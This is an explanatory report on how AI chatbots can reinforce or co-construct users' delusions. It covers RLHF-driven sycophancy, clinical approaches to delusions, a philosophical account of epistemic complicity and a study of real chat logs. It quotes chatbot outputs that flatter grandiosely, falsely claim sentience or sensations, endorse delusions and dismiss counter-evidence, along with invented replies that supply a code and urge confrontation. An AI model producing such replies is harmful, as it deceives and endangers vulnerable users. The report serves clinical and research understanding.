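# AI chatbots and patients' false beliefs: telling support from complicity

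## What does it mean to say that a chatbot is complicit in a patient's belief?

An AI chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Most chatbots are general-purpose products, not medical devices, but people still bring them symptoms, fears and private convictions. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 2% to 24% for how common it is to use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice.

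Some of these users report that the conversations help them. But in some documented cases, the chatbot agreed with a false belief and helped the person build on it. "Complicity" is a natural word for this, although it normally applies to someone who knows what they are doing.

### How a chatbot comes to agree

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment of text from the text so far and adding it. This basic procedure doesn't check whether statements are true, so a reply can sound informed and sympathetic even if nothing in it has been verified.

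Developers then adjust the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample replies and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they rated highly. The raters have ordinary human biases, including a preference for information that supports what they already think. As Dohnány and colleagues explain, a model can therefore learn to validate beliefs, even inaccurate ones, because validation pleases raters in the short term. They call this a proxy failure, because the ratings stand in for accuracy, fairness and the user's long-term good, and a model trained to maximise ratings can drift away from all three. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter and validate the user beyond what the evidence supports. Chatbots also tend to abandon a position too readily when a user objects. Their agreement is therefore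 weak evidence that the user is right, but they usually sound confident, and users tend to underestimate the bias.

Long conversations make matters worse because at every turn the system feeds the model the whole conversation so far, along with any standing instructions from the company or the user. If the user voiced a suspicion an hour ago and the chatbot agreed, both messages help shape the next reply. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe the effect as role-play, in which the chatbot starts as a polite assistant and a user can coax it, knowingly or not, into quite a different role. A chatbot can also go on indefinitely, whereas a human listener would eventually get tired or irritated. Some products store information about the user and retrieve it later, so earlier conversations may still influence a new one.

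### Delusion, conviction and reality testing

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This definition depends on how the person holds the belief, so an odd idea that they are willing to reconsider is not a delusion.

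Conviction is how certain a person is of a belief, and it can rise or fall while the content of the belief stays the same. In the National Academy of Medicine's interview *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies early psychosis, describes conviction as a spectrum from 1 to 100%. He also describes a 0-to-6 scale on which ordinary people typically score 1 or 2, an attenuated and troubling idea scores 3 to 5, and a full delusion scores 6. He says a chatbot can raise conviction, from 20 to 30%, say, or from 99 to 100%, by reinforcing an unusual idea the person already had. He thinks chatbots probably more often convince people with an existing psychotic disorder to stop taking medication, though the media report those cases less. He considers psychosis irreversible once conviction reaches 100%, a strong claim for which he cites no study in the interview.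 He also says that many patients do very well on medication, though they stay vulnerable to relapse.

People ordinarily keep their convictions in check through reality testing, which means comparing a belief with evidence and with other people's judgement. Much of this happens without anyone noticing, as when a friend looks puzzled or a sister asks how the neighbours could know that.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot her neighbours are listening to her through the wall. "That sounds frightening" is validation of feeling, because the chatbot acknowledges her fear but leaves open whether anyone is listening. "You're right, they are monitoring you" is endorsement, because the chatbot is telling her the belief is true. If the chatbot goes on to suggest that the neighbours' new router is a recording device, that is co-construction, because it has helped build the belief by adding content, reasons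 or certainty.

### The comparison with folie à deux

Long before chatbots, patients believed that the radio or the television was speaking to them, and nobody concluded that broadcasting causes psychosis. In an April 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, the psychiatrist John Torous says chatbots are different because they really do talk back. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to her, because television runs one way.

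Several psychiatrists have looked for a precedent in *folie à deux* (French for "madness of two"), a disorder in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classical form, a dominant partner has the delusion first and passes it to the other, and separating the pair is a traditional treatment. Dohnány and colleagues propose a "technological" version. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the user's conviction grows, and the user's stronger statement becomes context for the chatbot's next reply. They call this loop bidirectional belief amplification.

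To test whether such a loop can arise, they had two copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, talk to each other about a team lunch that the "user" had not been invited to. One copy played users with varying levels of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in either side's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. However, no patient took part, the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to feed the paranoia, and another copy of the same model did the scoring. The experiment makes the loop plausible as a pattern in text but doesn't show how far a person's thinking would follow it.

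Augustin and colleagues accept that the comparison to folie à deux captures a slow drift of belief with nobody there to resist it. They would use the term as a metaphor, not as a diagnosis. They argue that a chatbot has no belief of its own to share and is not a dominant partner passing on a finished delusion, and that the chatbot and patient don't share a social world as a mother and daughter or a married couple do. Dohnány and colleagues had already conceded the main point, since they use "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for its capacity to play a character who has beliefs. The two groups hardly differ about what happens in the conversation.

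The chatbot's lack of belief also matters in practice. When both parties are human, a psychiatrist can interview the second person to find out what she thinks. A chatbot can't be examined this way, but the psychiatrist may be able to read everything it wrote in a stored log of the conversation.

### Four roles a chatbot can play

The loop is only one way a chatbot can be involved in a delusion. Torous, who directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, published a typology in 2026 that sorts cases by the chatbot's role. He wrote it with Matthew Flathers, a software engineer, and Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia. The definitions below come from their typology, but the examples are invented.

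| Role | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | A man with no psychiatric history asks for help with a crossword, drifts into nightly talk about hidden codes, and within a month is certain that the newspapers are addressing him. |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already existed | A woman whose paranoia has been quiet for two years asks whether her colleagues were laughing at her. The chatbot says that it sounds deliberate, and her old fear returns. |
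| Co-author | Takes part in developing a harmful narrative | A student says that he has a mission. The chatbot gives the mission a name, a history and a first step for Monday. |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | A retired teacher believes that a conscious being lives inside the chatbot and sends her signals through the streetlights. |

The roles have different criteria, so one patient's case can fit several of them. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the patient's health before using the chatbot, co-author depends on what the chatbot wrote, and object depends on what the patient believes. Only the co-author role can be identified more or less directly from a chat log. Calling a chatbot a catalyst is a causal claim about a person who might have fallen ill anyway. Torous considers such cases very rare and very hard to prove, especially from press reports that may omit a family history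 of schizophrenia.

A chatbot can be the object of a patient's belief without being complicit in it. The retired teacher could hold her belief even if the chatbot consistently denied being conscious. Torous gives the case of someone already developing schizophrenia who comes to think that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That illness would probably continue without the chatbot. By contrast, when someone with a well-managed illness loses sleep for weeks over a simulated romance, the chatbot is making things worse.

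### Can something without intentions be complicit?

In ethics and law, an accomplice can share the blame for a wrong that somebody else commits. In *Epistemic Complicity*, the philosopher Cameron Boult (2024) argues that the same is true in the "epistemic" domain of belief, evidence and inquiry, where one person can share responsibility for another's bad believing.

Philosophers disagree about what complicity requires. Christopher Kutz thinks an accomplice must intend to take part in a shared project. Boult follows Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who think knowingly making a causal contribution is enough. He uses their example of a man who wants sleeping pills so that he can drug his husband and spend the night with a lover. A doctor who knows and dislikes the plan but prescribes the pills for the money seems complicit, even though the two share no goal. The doctor would not seem complicit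 if they reasonably believed the man would take the pills himself.

On Boult's Causal Account, someone is complicit in an epistemic harm or wrongdoing only if:

1. they contribute to it causally, and do so voluntarily or at least not by accident;
2. they make that contribution knowingly, or in ignorance for which they are to blame;
3. they know that what they contribute to is epistemically wrong or harmful, or are to blame for not knowing.

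These are minimum conditions. A shared aim can make the complicity worse, as can a contribution that is more central to the harm or harder to reverse. Boult's main example is Carl, a newscaster who writes divisive monologues purely for ratings. Carl disbelieves much of what he tells his viewers and shares none of their aims, but Boult still holds him partly responsible for their bad reasoning.

Like a chatbot's, Carl's persuasive words do not express his beliefs, but he knows what he is doing. A chatbot could meet the first condition if its replies did strengthen the belief, since agreement that training has made habitual is hardly an accident. The other two conditions concern knowledge and blame. One might argue that a model "knows" in some thin sense that paranoia is harmful, but it is much harder to make sense of the claim that it ought to have known better.

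One response is to keep the same conditions but attribute complicity to the company that trained the chatbot or the one that released it to the public. This fits Boult's account rather well, because he cares about what a contributor could reasonably expect and counts some omissions as contributions. A developer doesn't need to know of a particular patient. It is enough that the developer could foresee a sycophantic product reaching people with fragile beliefs, and researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2023. Developers have a partial defence because, as Dohnány and colleagues stress, no amount of testing can reveal everything a model has learned. But the same researchers allow that sycophancy itself may have been predictable, at least in hindsight. The case against the company is currently weaker on causation. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established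 that a chatbot caused a delusion, and without a causal contribution Boult's first condition fails for the company as well.

Alternatively, "complicit" can describe a chatbot's function, meaning that its replies contributed to a false or unjustified belief, whatever was or was not going on inside it. Psychiatrists writing on the subject already use other words this way. Augustin and colleagues, for instance, describe chatbot behaviour as patterns of output and disclaim any implication of agency or inner states. This functional sense lets a clinician look for complicity in a chat log without first settling what a machine can know. But "complicit" still sounds like an accusation, and may encourage people to imagine that there is someone behind the screen, which is a mistake some of these patients make.

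Another reason to drop the blame is that a person with a delusion is ill, whereas Boult's central cases involve a principal who is also at fault, like the viewers who reason badly about politics. Boult's definition covers "harm" as well as wrongdoing, so it can include a blameless patient. But the ordinary word "complicit" implies a culprit and an accomplice, and neither idea is appropriate in a consulting room.

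This report uses "epistemic complicity" in a functional sense, to mean contributing to another person's false or unjustified belief, without assuming intent or blame. What companies owe their users is a separate question. The phrase comes from philosophy and is not an established clinical term, so clinicians who use it in a patient's notes should also describe what the chatbot did.

### "AI psychosis" or "AI-associated delusions"

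The press calls the whole phenomenon "AI psychosis", and some researchers use the name with caveats. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it only as a descriptive label and propose no new diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call the term provisional. Kumari and co-authors (2026), in an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, prefer "chatbot psychosis" and treat the phenomenon as "no longer just a hypothesis".

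Many clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", partly because "psychosis" is broader than the reports justify. Psychosis covers delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who still use the term "psychosis", note that the available accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, had delusions and disrupted sleep but no hallucinations. Because a delusion is itself a psychotic symptom, "psychosis" is correct here but vague.

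The larger worry is that the term "AI psychosis" suggests an illness caused by AI, just as "alcohol poisoning" names a condition caused by alcohol. Torous complains that the label is now applied to any case involving AI, which makes it harder to notice the people in whom a chatbot may have triggered an illness. When he read about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a surge of patients at his clinic, but the surge never came. Girgis says that people often also use the term for chatbots that reinforce suicidal thoughts, which he does not regard as psychosis. Because the term covers such different cases, a clinician cannot learn much about a particular patient from it.

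"Associated" is the more cautious word, but Augustin and colleagues reserve "AI-associated delusions" for beliefs that a person and a chatbot have actively co-constructed. Their definition therefore includes part of what researchers still need to show in each case. The term is more useful if it covers any delusion that arises or worsens alongside chatbot use, whatever the cause.

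## Where does support end and co-construction begin?

Long before chatbots existed, the standard advice to psychiatrists was not to discuss a patient's delusions, and it remained so for decades. *Helping patients with paranoid and suspicious thoughts* (Freeman and Garety, 2006) quotes an influential textbook's advice, repeated in every edition from 1954 to 1969, that arguing with a paranoid patient about his delusions was a waste of time, but that he might be persuaded to keep them to himself. The 2015 meta-analysis *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis show a sustainable effect on delusions?* recounts that many clinicians also feared that tackling a delusion directly would make it worse. Clinicians now have a different rule, which is a useful starting point for chatbots.

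### Neither arguing nor agreeing

The rule comes largely from cognitive therapy, a talking treatment in which therapist and patient examine and test the patient's beliefs together. Turkington and Siddle (1998), in *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions*, describe the therapist as walking a tightrope of "non-confrontation and non-collusion", where collusion means going along with the delusion. They want therapist and patient to try out one hypothesis after another, as researchers would. The therapist might grant that the patient's explanation is possible and then ask whether there could be another.

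Freeman and Garety add that the therapist should comment on the patient's distress, for example by saying "It must make you very anxious", without agreeing that the threat is real. They advise against any challenge in the early sessions, because an inexpert challenge amounts to not listening.

Their reason is that a delusion is usually the best explanation the patient has found for a strange experience. Suppose a man feels anxious whenever he goes out and notices strangers looking at him. "They know about my past" explains all of this, while "you are ill" explains little of it. The therapist therefore tries to work out with him another explanation that accounts for just as much, for example that he was bullied for years and now expects threat and sees it everywhere.

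In Turkington and Siddle's main case, David, who entered hospital at 51, believed that the Mafia had been watching him for more than 20 years and that drivers flashed their lights to one another to signal his presence. His therapists never told him he was wrong. They asked him to rate, as a percentage, how strongly he believed this and several alternative explanations, and he went out with a nurse to look for flashing cars. To his surprise he saw few, and most of those had an ordinary explanation. His conviction began to weaken, and he agreed for the first time to take antipsychotic medication. He became depressed as the delusion receded, since it had made him feel special, but six years later it had not returned. Turkington and Siddle admit that they can't tell whether the therapy or the medication led to his improvement.

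The wider evidence for this kind of therapy is respectable but not overwhelming. Freeman and Garety report that about 20% of patients with persistent symptoms do very well and another 40% make important improvements. Panayi, Berry and colleagues (2026), in *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta‐Synthesis of Service User's Experiences*, call the therapy's efficacy "modest". These results are for the whole treatment, so they can't show how much avoiding collusion contributes.

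### What happens when a clinician avoids, contradicts or validates

Recordings of real consultations show how hard the rule is to follow. For *Engagement of Patients with Psychosis in the Medical Consultation*, McCabe, Heath and colleagues (2002) filmed 32 outpatient appointments with seven London psychiatrists and studied them using conversation analysis, which covers pauses, laughter and timing as well as words. The patients kept trying to talk about what they believed. The doctors hesitated, answered questions with questions and, when a relative was in the room, sometimes smiled or laughed. Early in one appointment, a patient said that people were against him because he was God, and the doctor wrote notes and turned to the man's mother. Near the end, the patient asked why nobody believed him, and the doctor replied, "What should I say now?" and laughed.

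In a later editorial, *Communication and psychosis* (2008), McCabe and Stefan Priebe argue that avoiding the subject of a patient's delusions at first seems to lead to open disagreement later. They also report that many clinicians avoid it on principle, because they think letting a patient talk about a delusion is already a form of collusion.

Psychiatrists seem to be bolder when they meet a patient for the first time. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded 14 such meetings at a hospital in Rome and found 296 passages about delusions. In 127 of them the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed. These questions caused no dispute, and neither did questions about how the belief affected the patient's feelings and behaviour. But the psychiatrists also challenged the belief in 76 passages, and patients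 sometimes responded by defending it. One psychiatrist asked a patient convinced of bringing bad luck whether there was the slightest chance of a mistake, and the patient said there was none. Even a gentle alternative could fail. A patient who believed worms were eating their body answered "I am decomposing" when the psychiatrist pointed out that the patient's parents disagreed.

Neither study followed the patients afterwards, so we don't know whether contradiction hardened anyone's delusion. The studies show only that it often fails at the time. Zangrilli and colleagues also point out that a psychiatrist sometimes has to question a belief to find out how fixed it is.

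*The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* (Lüllmann and Lincoln, 2013) compared contradiction with validation more directly. German students imagined that someone was persecuting them and tracing their phone and internet connections, then described this to an experimenter in a white coat. She told half of them, in a friendly voice, that the belief was not real and was a symptom of mental illness. She expressed understanding for the other half's feelings and reactions, and mentioned that she too sometimes felt observed. The second group was more willing to accept psychological treatment, and to accept it from her, with medium-sized effects. The groups did not differ in their willingness to take medication.

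However, seven students commented that the validating clinician had confirmed their paranoid thoughts. Lüllmann and Lincoln consider this a smaller risk than offending the patient, and argue that feeling believed need not strengthen a delusion. This is a judgement rather than a finding, because they didn't measure conviction and their 79 participants were healthy students. It also concerns clinicians, who can notice when a patient mistakes validation for agreement and correct this at the next appointment. A sycophantic chatbot may respond with more agreement.

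### One message, five replies

In a hypothetical case, a man who lives alone writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. He says that the neighbours opposite are sending signals about him through their lights and that he is too scared to sleep. The five invented replies below range from validating his fear to fully co-constructing his belief.

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot writes | What changes |
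|---|---|---|
| Validation of feeling | "That sounds frightening, especially on your own at this hour. What have you been noticing?" | The chatbot acknowledges his fear. The claim about the lights is still his alone, and still open. |
| Silence on the belief | "You need some sleep. Close the curtains, put your phone away and breathe slowly." | The chatbot helps with the sleeplessness and ignores the claim. He can read the silence as he likes. |
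| Conditional agreement | "If they are signalling, there is probably a pattern. Do the flashes come in groups?" | The chatbot starts to reason from the claim and gives him the idea of a pattern. |
| Endorsement | "You're right. That many flashes can't be a coincidence. They are signalling about you." | The chatbot vouches for the claim, so he is no longer the only one making it. |
| New "evidence" and a plan | "Two short flashes mean that the target is at home. Film them tonight and confront them tomorrow." | The belief now includes a code he had never mentioned, and he has something to do about it. |

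Silence on the belief may not be safe. The London psychiatrists tried roughly that, and their patients kept coming back to the subject. The practical advice could also help sustain the belief. Freeman and Garety explain that people with paranoid beliefs often adopt "safety behaviours", such as avoiding other people, which stop them from finding out that nothing would have happened. Closing the curtains may help him sleep, but it could also become a safety behaviour.

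Conditional agreement is the hardest reply to judge, because good therapists use it too. Turkington and Siddle describe a patient who says she is the Queen of Spain. Her therapist proposes that they presume for a minute that she is, in which case there must have been a coronation and she must speak excellent Spanish. The therapist waits until the patient has begun to have doubts, and chooses implications that could turn out to be false. The chatbot in the example instead suggests something the user is almost bound to find, since anyone who watches a row of windows for long enough will see some lights go on and off in groups. Once he reports a pattern, he and the chatbot are likely to start discussing the belief as fact.

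*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this gradual acceptance matters more than warmth. In the study, a language model played 30 invented people, each with and without a delusion, in conversations with six chatbots. The chatbots' failures to respond safely were associated with their accumulated acceptance of the user's premises, not with emotional validation. The study can't entirely rule out an effect of validation, because human raters agreed much less about it than about safety, and a noisy measure tends to hide real relationships. But the results, though from simulated users, support the clinical view that a reply can be kind without accepting the premise.

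A reply that endorses the man's belief leaves its content unchanged but gives him a second opinion in its favour. The last reply goes further by giving him a code and a plan. Its instruction to film the lights resembles David's homework, but David counted flashing cars with a nurse, after other explanations had been raised, and a low count was evidence against his belief. The man with the camera will record some flashes, but he is not collecting anything that could count against his belief.

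The plan to confront the neighbours is even more dangerous. Freeman and Garety note that people are more likely to act on persecutory beliefs than on any other kind of delusion. Before his treatment, and with no chatbot involved, David stabbed an 85-year-old neighbour who he thought was a conspirator.

Co-construction can therefore begin as early as the third reply, before the chatbot has endorsed anything. Even if the chatbot never agrees with the patient, its helpful questions may supply much of the delusion.

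### Five tests

The following tests are this report's own, based on the clinical literature and the example above, and nobody has validated them. They apply to what the chatbot wrote, and a "yes" to any of them is a reason for concern.

1. Does the chatbot add content to the belief that the patient had not supplied? The code of two short flashes is an example. Mentioning that loose bulbs flicker also adds content, but to a rival explanation.
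2. Does it raise certainty beyond what the evidence supports? The man writes that the neighbours might be signalling, and the chatbot replies that they are.
3. Does it explain away counter-evidence? He remembers that the lights also flickered during a week when he was away, and the chatbot suggests that the neighbours were practising.
4. Does it set the patient against those who doubt? His sister blames the wiring, and the chatbot tells him that she isn't ready to face the truth.
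5. Does it encourage action on the belief? Confronting the neighbours or moving out would count. Checking the belief with someone else, in a way that could prove it wrong, would not.

The first two tests follow from the definition of co-construction. The third and fourth concern how a person might still discover a mistake. In Freeman and Garety's model, suspicions turn into near certainties when people fail to consider alternatives and favour evidence that confirms what they already think. People who distrust others also tend to brood on their fears alone, so nobody gets the chance to correct them. This is why it matters whether the man still listens to his sister. The fifth test is included because an action can do harm regardless of its effect on the belief.

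A single reply that affirms a false belief doesn't prove much. In their editorial, McCabe and Priebe list several answers a psychiatrist could give to a patient who asked why people didn't believe he was God. One takes the patient's perspective by remarking that people did not believe Jesus either. A chatbot that wrote this would fail the third test, because the reply uses other people's disbelief to support the patient's belief. A psychiatrist who says it can watch how the patient reacts and change course. For a chatbot, a run of such replies is more worrying than a single one.

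Readers may be able to apply at least part of this list consistently. Aquilina and colleagues' human raters agreed fairly well on how far a reply confirmed a delusion, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored simulated conversations, one reply at a time. No one has shown that people would agree on all five tests, or that a "yes" predicts what happens to the patient.

### Hard cases

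Fiction fails all five tests but is usually harmless. If a novelist asks for a thriller about neighbours who signal through their lights, the chatbot should invent a code, make the hero certain it is real and have his sister doubt him. Nobody believes the story, so the chatbot is not complicit in a false belief. But a user can come to believe a story without saying so. Two warning signs are that the hero takes on the user's own name and street, or that the user asks whether the code would work on his own neighbours. At that point the chatbot should drop the story and speak to the user directly. If it stays in character, the five tests apply in full, even if he first asked for fiction.

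Shared religious belief is different because the person does hold it. Turkington and Siddle's proposed definition of a delusion refers to "consensual agreement" and to the patient's social, educational, cultural and religious background. A woman whose church teaches that God answers prayer is not deluded when she prays for guidance, and a chatbot that suggests a psalm is not complicit. It would be different if the chatbot told her that God had chosen her to expose her pastor, and that the congregation's doubts were a test of her faith. Her fellow believers would probably not recognise this as part of their religion, so a clinician can learn a good deal by asking what they think of it. But agreement is an imperfect guide, because whole groups can share a false suspicion and a chatbot rarely knows which community a user belongs to.

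Some odd claims also turn out to be true. Freeman and Garety observe that a delusion may contain some truth, as when someone has had a real dispute with one neighbour and comes to believe that the whole neighbourhood is watching. They cite a large Dutch survey in which psychiatrists judged that 3.3% of people had an actual delusion. Another 3.8% had agreed with a survey item meant to detect delusions, but their beliefs proved plausible or well founded. A chatbot that contradicted every strange story would therefore often be wrong.

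Suppose the neighbours really were flashing their lights to torment the man. The chatbot that endorsed his claim was right by luck, because it had only his message to go on. The chatbot that asked what he had noticed served him just as well, and would have served him better if he had been mistaken. If he then produced a letter in which the neighbours admitted it, the chatbot could reasonably become more certain, which is why the second test refers to the evidence.

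The most uncomfortable case is a patient whose complaint is genuine and whose doctor has dismissed it. For example, a doctor tells a woman that her abdominal pain is stress. A chatbot then tells her that pain like hers can have several physical causes, that she should keep a record of it and that she could ask for a second opinion. This is good advice, though it could be misread as adding content, setting her against her doctor and encouraging action. Each suggestion leads to an examination or test that could show there is nothing physically wrong, and to another person who can judge the result. The chatbot would fail the tests if it named a disease as certain, or told her that a normal scan only proved how little doctors know.

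She may also have had no chance to object in the consulting room. *Talking about chronic pain*, a study of pain clinic consultations, describes how patients and doctors can disagree about psychological explanations of pain, and notes that people often avoid voicing such disagreements openly. She may first voice hers to a chatbot. A reader of that conversation who assumes that the doctor was right will mistake the chatbot's support for complicity.

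### Who decides that a belief is false?

This suggests a broader objection to the tests, which are meant for false or unjustified beliefs. In a clinic, the psychiatrist usually decides which beliefs are false, and may also be able to keep the patient in hospital. Freeman and Garety acknowledge that patients may hide their paranoid thoughts for this reason. It seems unfair, and sometimes unsafe, to make one party the sole judge of what is true.

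Clinicians can consider more than whether a belief is false when judging whether it is a delusion. Freeman and Garety adopt the psychologist Oltmanns's proposal that a belief is more likely to count as a delusion the more implausible, unfounded, strongly held, unshared, distressing and preoccupying it is. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. A clinician can ask the man how sure he is, what would change his mind, and how the belief affects his sleep and his friendships. He is well placed to answer these questions, and he may be willing to even if he and the clinician never agree about the lights.

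This helps but doesn't remove the problem. A man whose neighbours really are harassing him will also be certain, distressed and unable to think about much else. How he responds to evidence is more informative, but someone has to decide what counts as evidence. The fairest method is probably the one David's therapists used, in which patient and clinician agree on a check before either knows the result. False beliefs also aren't always harmful. As Freeman and Garety point out, some people enjoy their grandiose delusions, and some keep their jobs and relationships while holding beliefs that nobody else accepts. A clinician may have little reason to challenge such a belief.

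The chatbot is in a weaker position than any of them, since it can't see the street, visit the neighbours or ring the man's sister. But it can avoid inventing a code for the neighbours without knowing whether they are signalling.

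## What do chatbots say in conversations where this has happened?

The five replies to the man who couldn't sleep were invented. The fullest source of real replies is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study led from Stanford University. Moore, Mehta and colleagues analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

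### Nineteen people and their chat logs

Many of the participants came from a support group for people with such experiences. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reports that the group, the Human Line Project in Quebec, provided much of the data. Other participants had already appeared in widely read press stories. The researchers looked only for people who said they had been harmed, so the study can't show how often such harm happens.

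The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two people's logs account for almost half of the messages. Most of the percentages below are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the person with 121,415 messages counts no more than the person with 125.

About 81% of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 11.8% were with the later GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content from both, but had too little data to compare them. For nine participants, they could not tell which model had written the replies.

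Nine of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved the idea that the chatbot was conscious. Jared Moore, the first author, said that some users "think that they've found a uniquely conscious chatbot" (Stanford University, 2026). Six logs included rituals, such as a special greeting meant to prove that "their" chatbot was still there. Only three people felt that someone was watching them, so persecutory beliefs like those of the man at the window are a minority here. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

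The researchers had no official diagnoses and no clinical record of what happened to the participants. They judged whether messages were delusional from the text, and some of the participants' beliefs might not have met a psychiatrist's definition of a delusion.

### How the researchers coded the messages

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes, each a label for one kind of behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They had almost 400,000 messages, too many to code by hand, so they used a language model. For each code, they gave the model a definition with examples, the message to be judged and some of the messages before it. The model then rated how clearly the message showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the message as a match if the score reached the cutoff they had set for that code.

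To check the results, seven of the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, three people to each message, without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.566, a moderate score on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a similar measure, so part of the difficulty is that the codes are hard to apply consistently.

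The model also erred mostly in one direction, wrongly flagging 116 of the 560 messages and missing only 8. In the half of the sample picked at random, it flagged the behaviour in 49 of 280 messages, while the human majority found it in 25. If the same is true of the logs as a whole, many of the percentages below are too high, and some could be about double the true figure. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for picking out messages that a person will then read.

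### Eight things the chatbots did

The table shows the chatbot codes that matter most for telling support from complicity. The last column gives the kappa between the language model and the human majority for each code. Each kappa is rough because it comes from just 20 messages.

| Code | Example from the study | Share of chatbot messages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective summary | The user has "essentially outlined a system" for storing magnetic energy. | 36.3% | 0.36 |
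| Grand significance | The idea is "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". | 37.5% | 0.24 |
| Dismissal of counter-evidence | A failed first test "does not mean your idea is wrong". | 2.7% | None (no matches in the sample) |
| Claim that others admire the user | The user will be "eventually trusted" and "probably heavily recruited". | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Claim of a unique connection | "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth" | 7.7% | 0.61 |
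| Claim of sentience | "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." | 21.2% | 0.89 |
| Claim of abilities it lacks | "I feel your feet on the Earth" | 36.7% | 0.25 |
| Endorsement of the delusion | A user with supernatural powers is "learning to walk with infinity inside him". | 29.4% | 0.49 |

**Reflective summary** means restating what the user has said to show understanding. The definition excludes summaries that add anything new, so a message that fits it does nothing to build a belief. But Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and then told the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. When one user said that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

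The researchers classify reflective summary as sycophancy and call it the most common type. But by their own count, positive affirmation, which they also classify as sycophancy, was far more common, appearing in 65% of chatbot messages. That category covers emotional reassurance as well as praise, so replying "That sounds frightening" to the man at the window could count as sycophantic.

The study's best-known result is that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. The March 2026 version of the paper gives the figure as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another, and the researchers' later summary uses over 70%. The total combines flattery with accurate paraphrase and ordinary kindness, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots were complicit in a belief.

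**Grand significance** is praise on a historical, cosmic or spiritual scale. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) includes an interview with Moore, who gives the examples "you're Einstein" and "that's a million dollar idea". The chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led one participant to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it. In the check, the human majority confirmed only four of the 13 messages the model flagged for this code, so the true rate may be well below 37.5%.

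**Dismissal of counter-evidence** was rare, partly because it can happen only when somebody has raised evidence. One participant, while discussing whether AI was conscious, showed the chatbot articles and told it what people they knew had said, and the chatbot dismissed all of it. It also persuaded them that they were in danger for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The low count is not very reassuring, since one such reply may undo the effect of a friend's objection. The count is also uncertain, because none of the 20 messages in the check turned out to be an example.

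Two of the codes concern other people. One covers a chatbot telling a user that others admire them or soon will, which suggests the user's idea has supporters who may not exist. The other covers a chatbot claiming a unique connection with the user, which compares it favourably with the people the user actually knows. The admiration code is less useful. One of the researchers' examples is a prediction that the people who know the user best will respond with "humor, support, and love", which a sensible friend might also say. In the check, the model flagged two messages for admiration, and the human majority rejected both.

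**Claims of sentience** are much easier to identify, and the model and the human raters nearly always agreed about them. The code covers any claim to feelings or consciousness, including "I love you". The chatbot made such claims in 18 of the 19 logs, and every participant wrote some messages that treated it as sentient. From reading the logs, Moore and colleagues thought this belief often came before others. A user who thinks they are talking to a conscious being may well trust it as a partner in scientific discovery.

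Chatbots **claim abilities they lack**. They describe physical sensations and make promises they can't keep, such as a promise of secrecy. One participant believed the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. Raters found these claims difficult to classify. Two of the three people who read "I feel your feet on the Earth" decided it didn't count, but the researchers later concluded that it probably should have.

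**Endorsement of the delusion** is the code closest to complicity. It applies when the chatbot treats something impossible or extremely implausible as true, and it excludes fiction, common religious beliefs and popular ideas such as astrology. These exclusions sensibly handle some of the hard cases above. But the code could miss a false belief about something plausible, such as a husband's affair.

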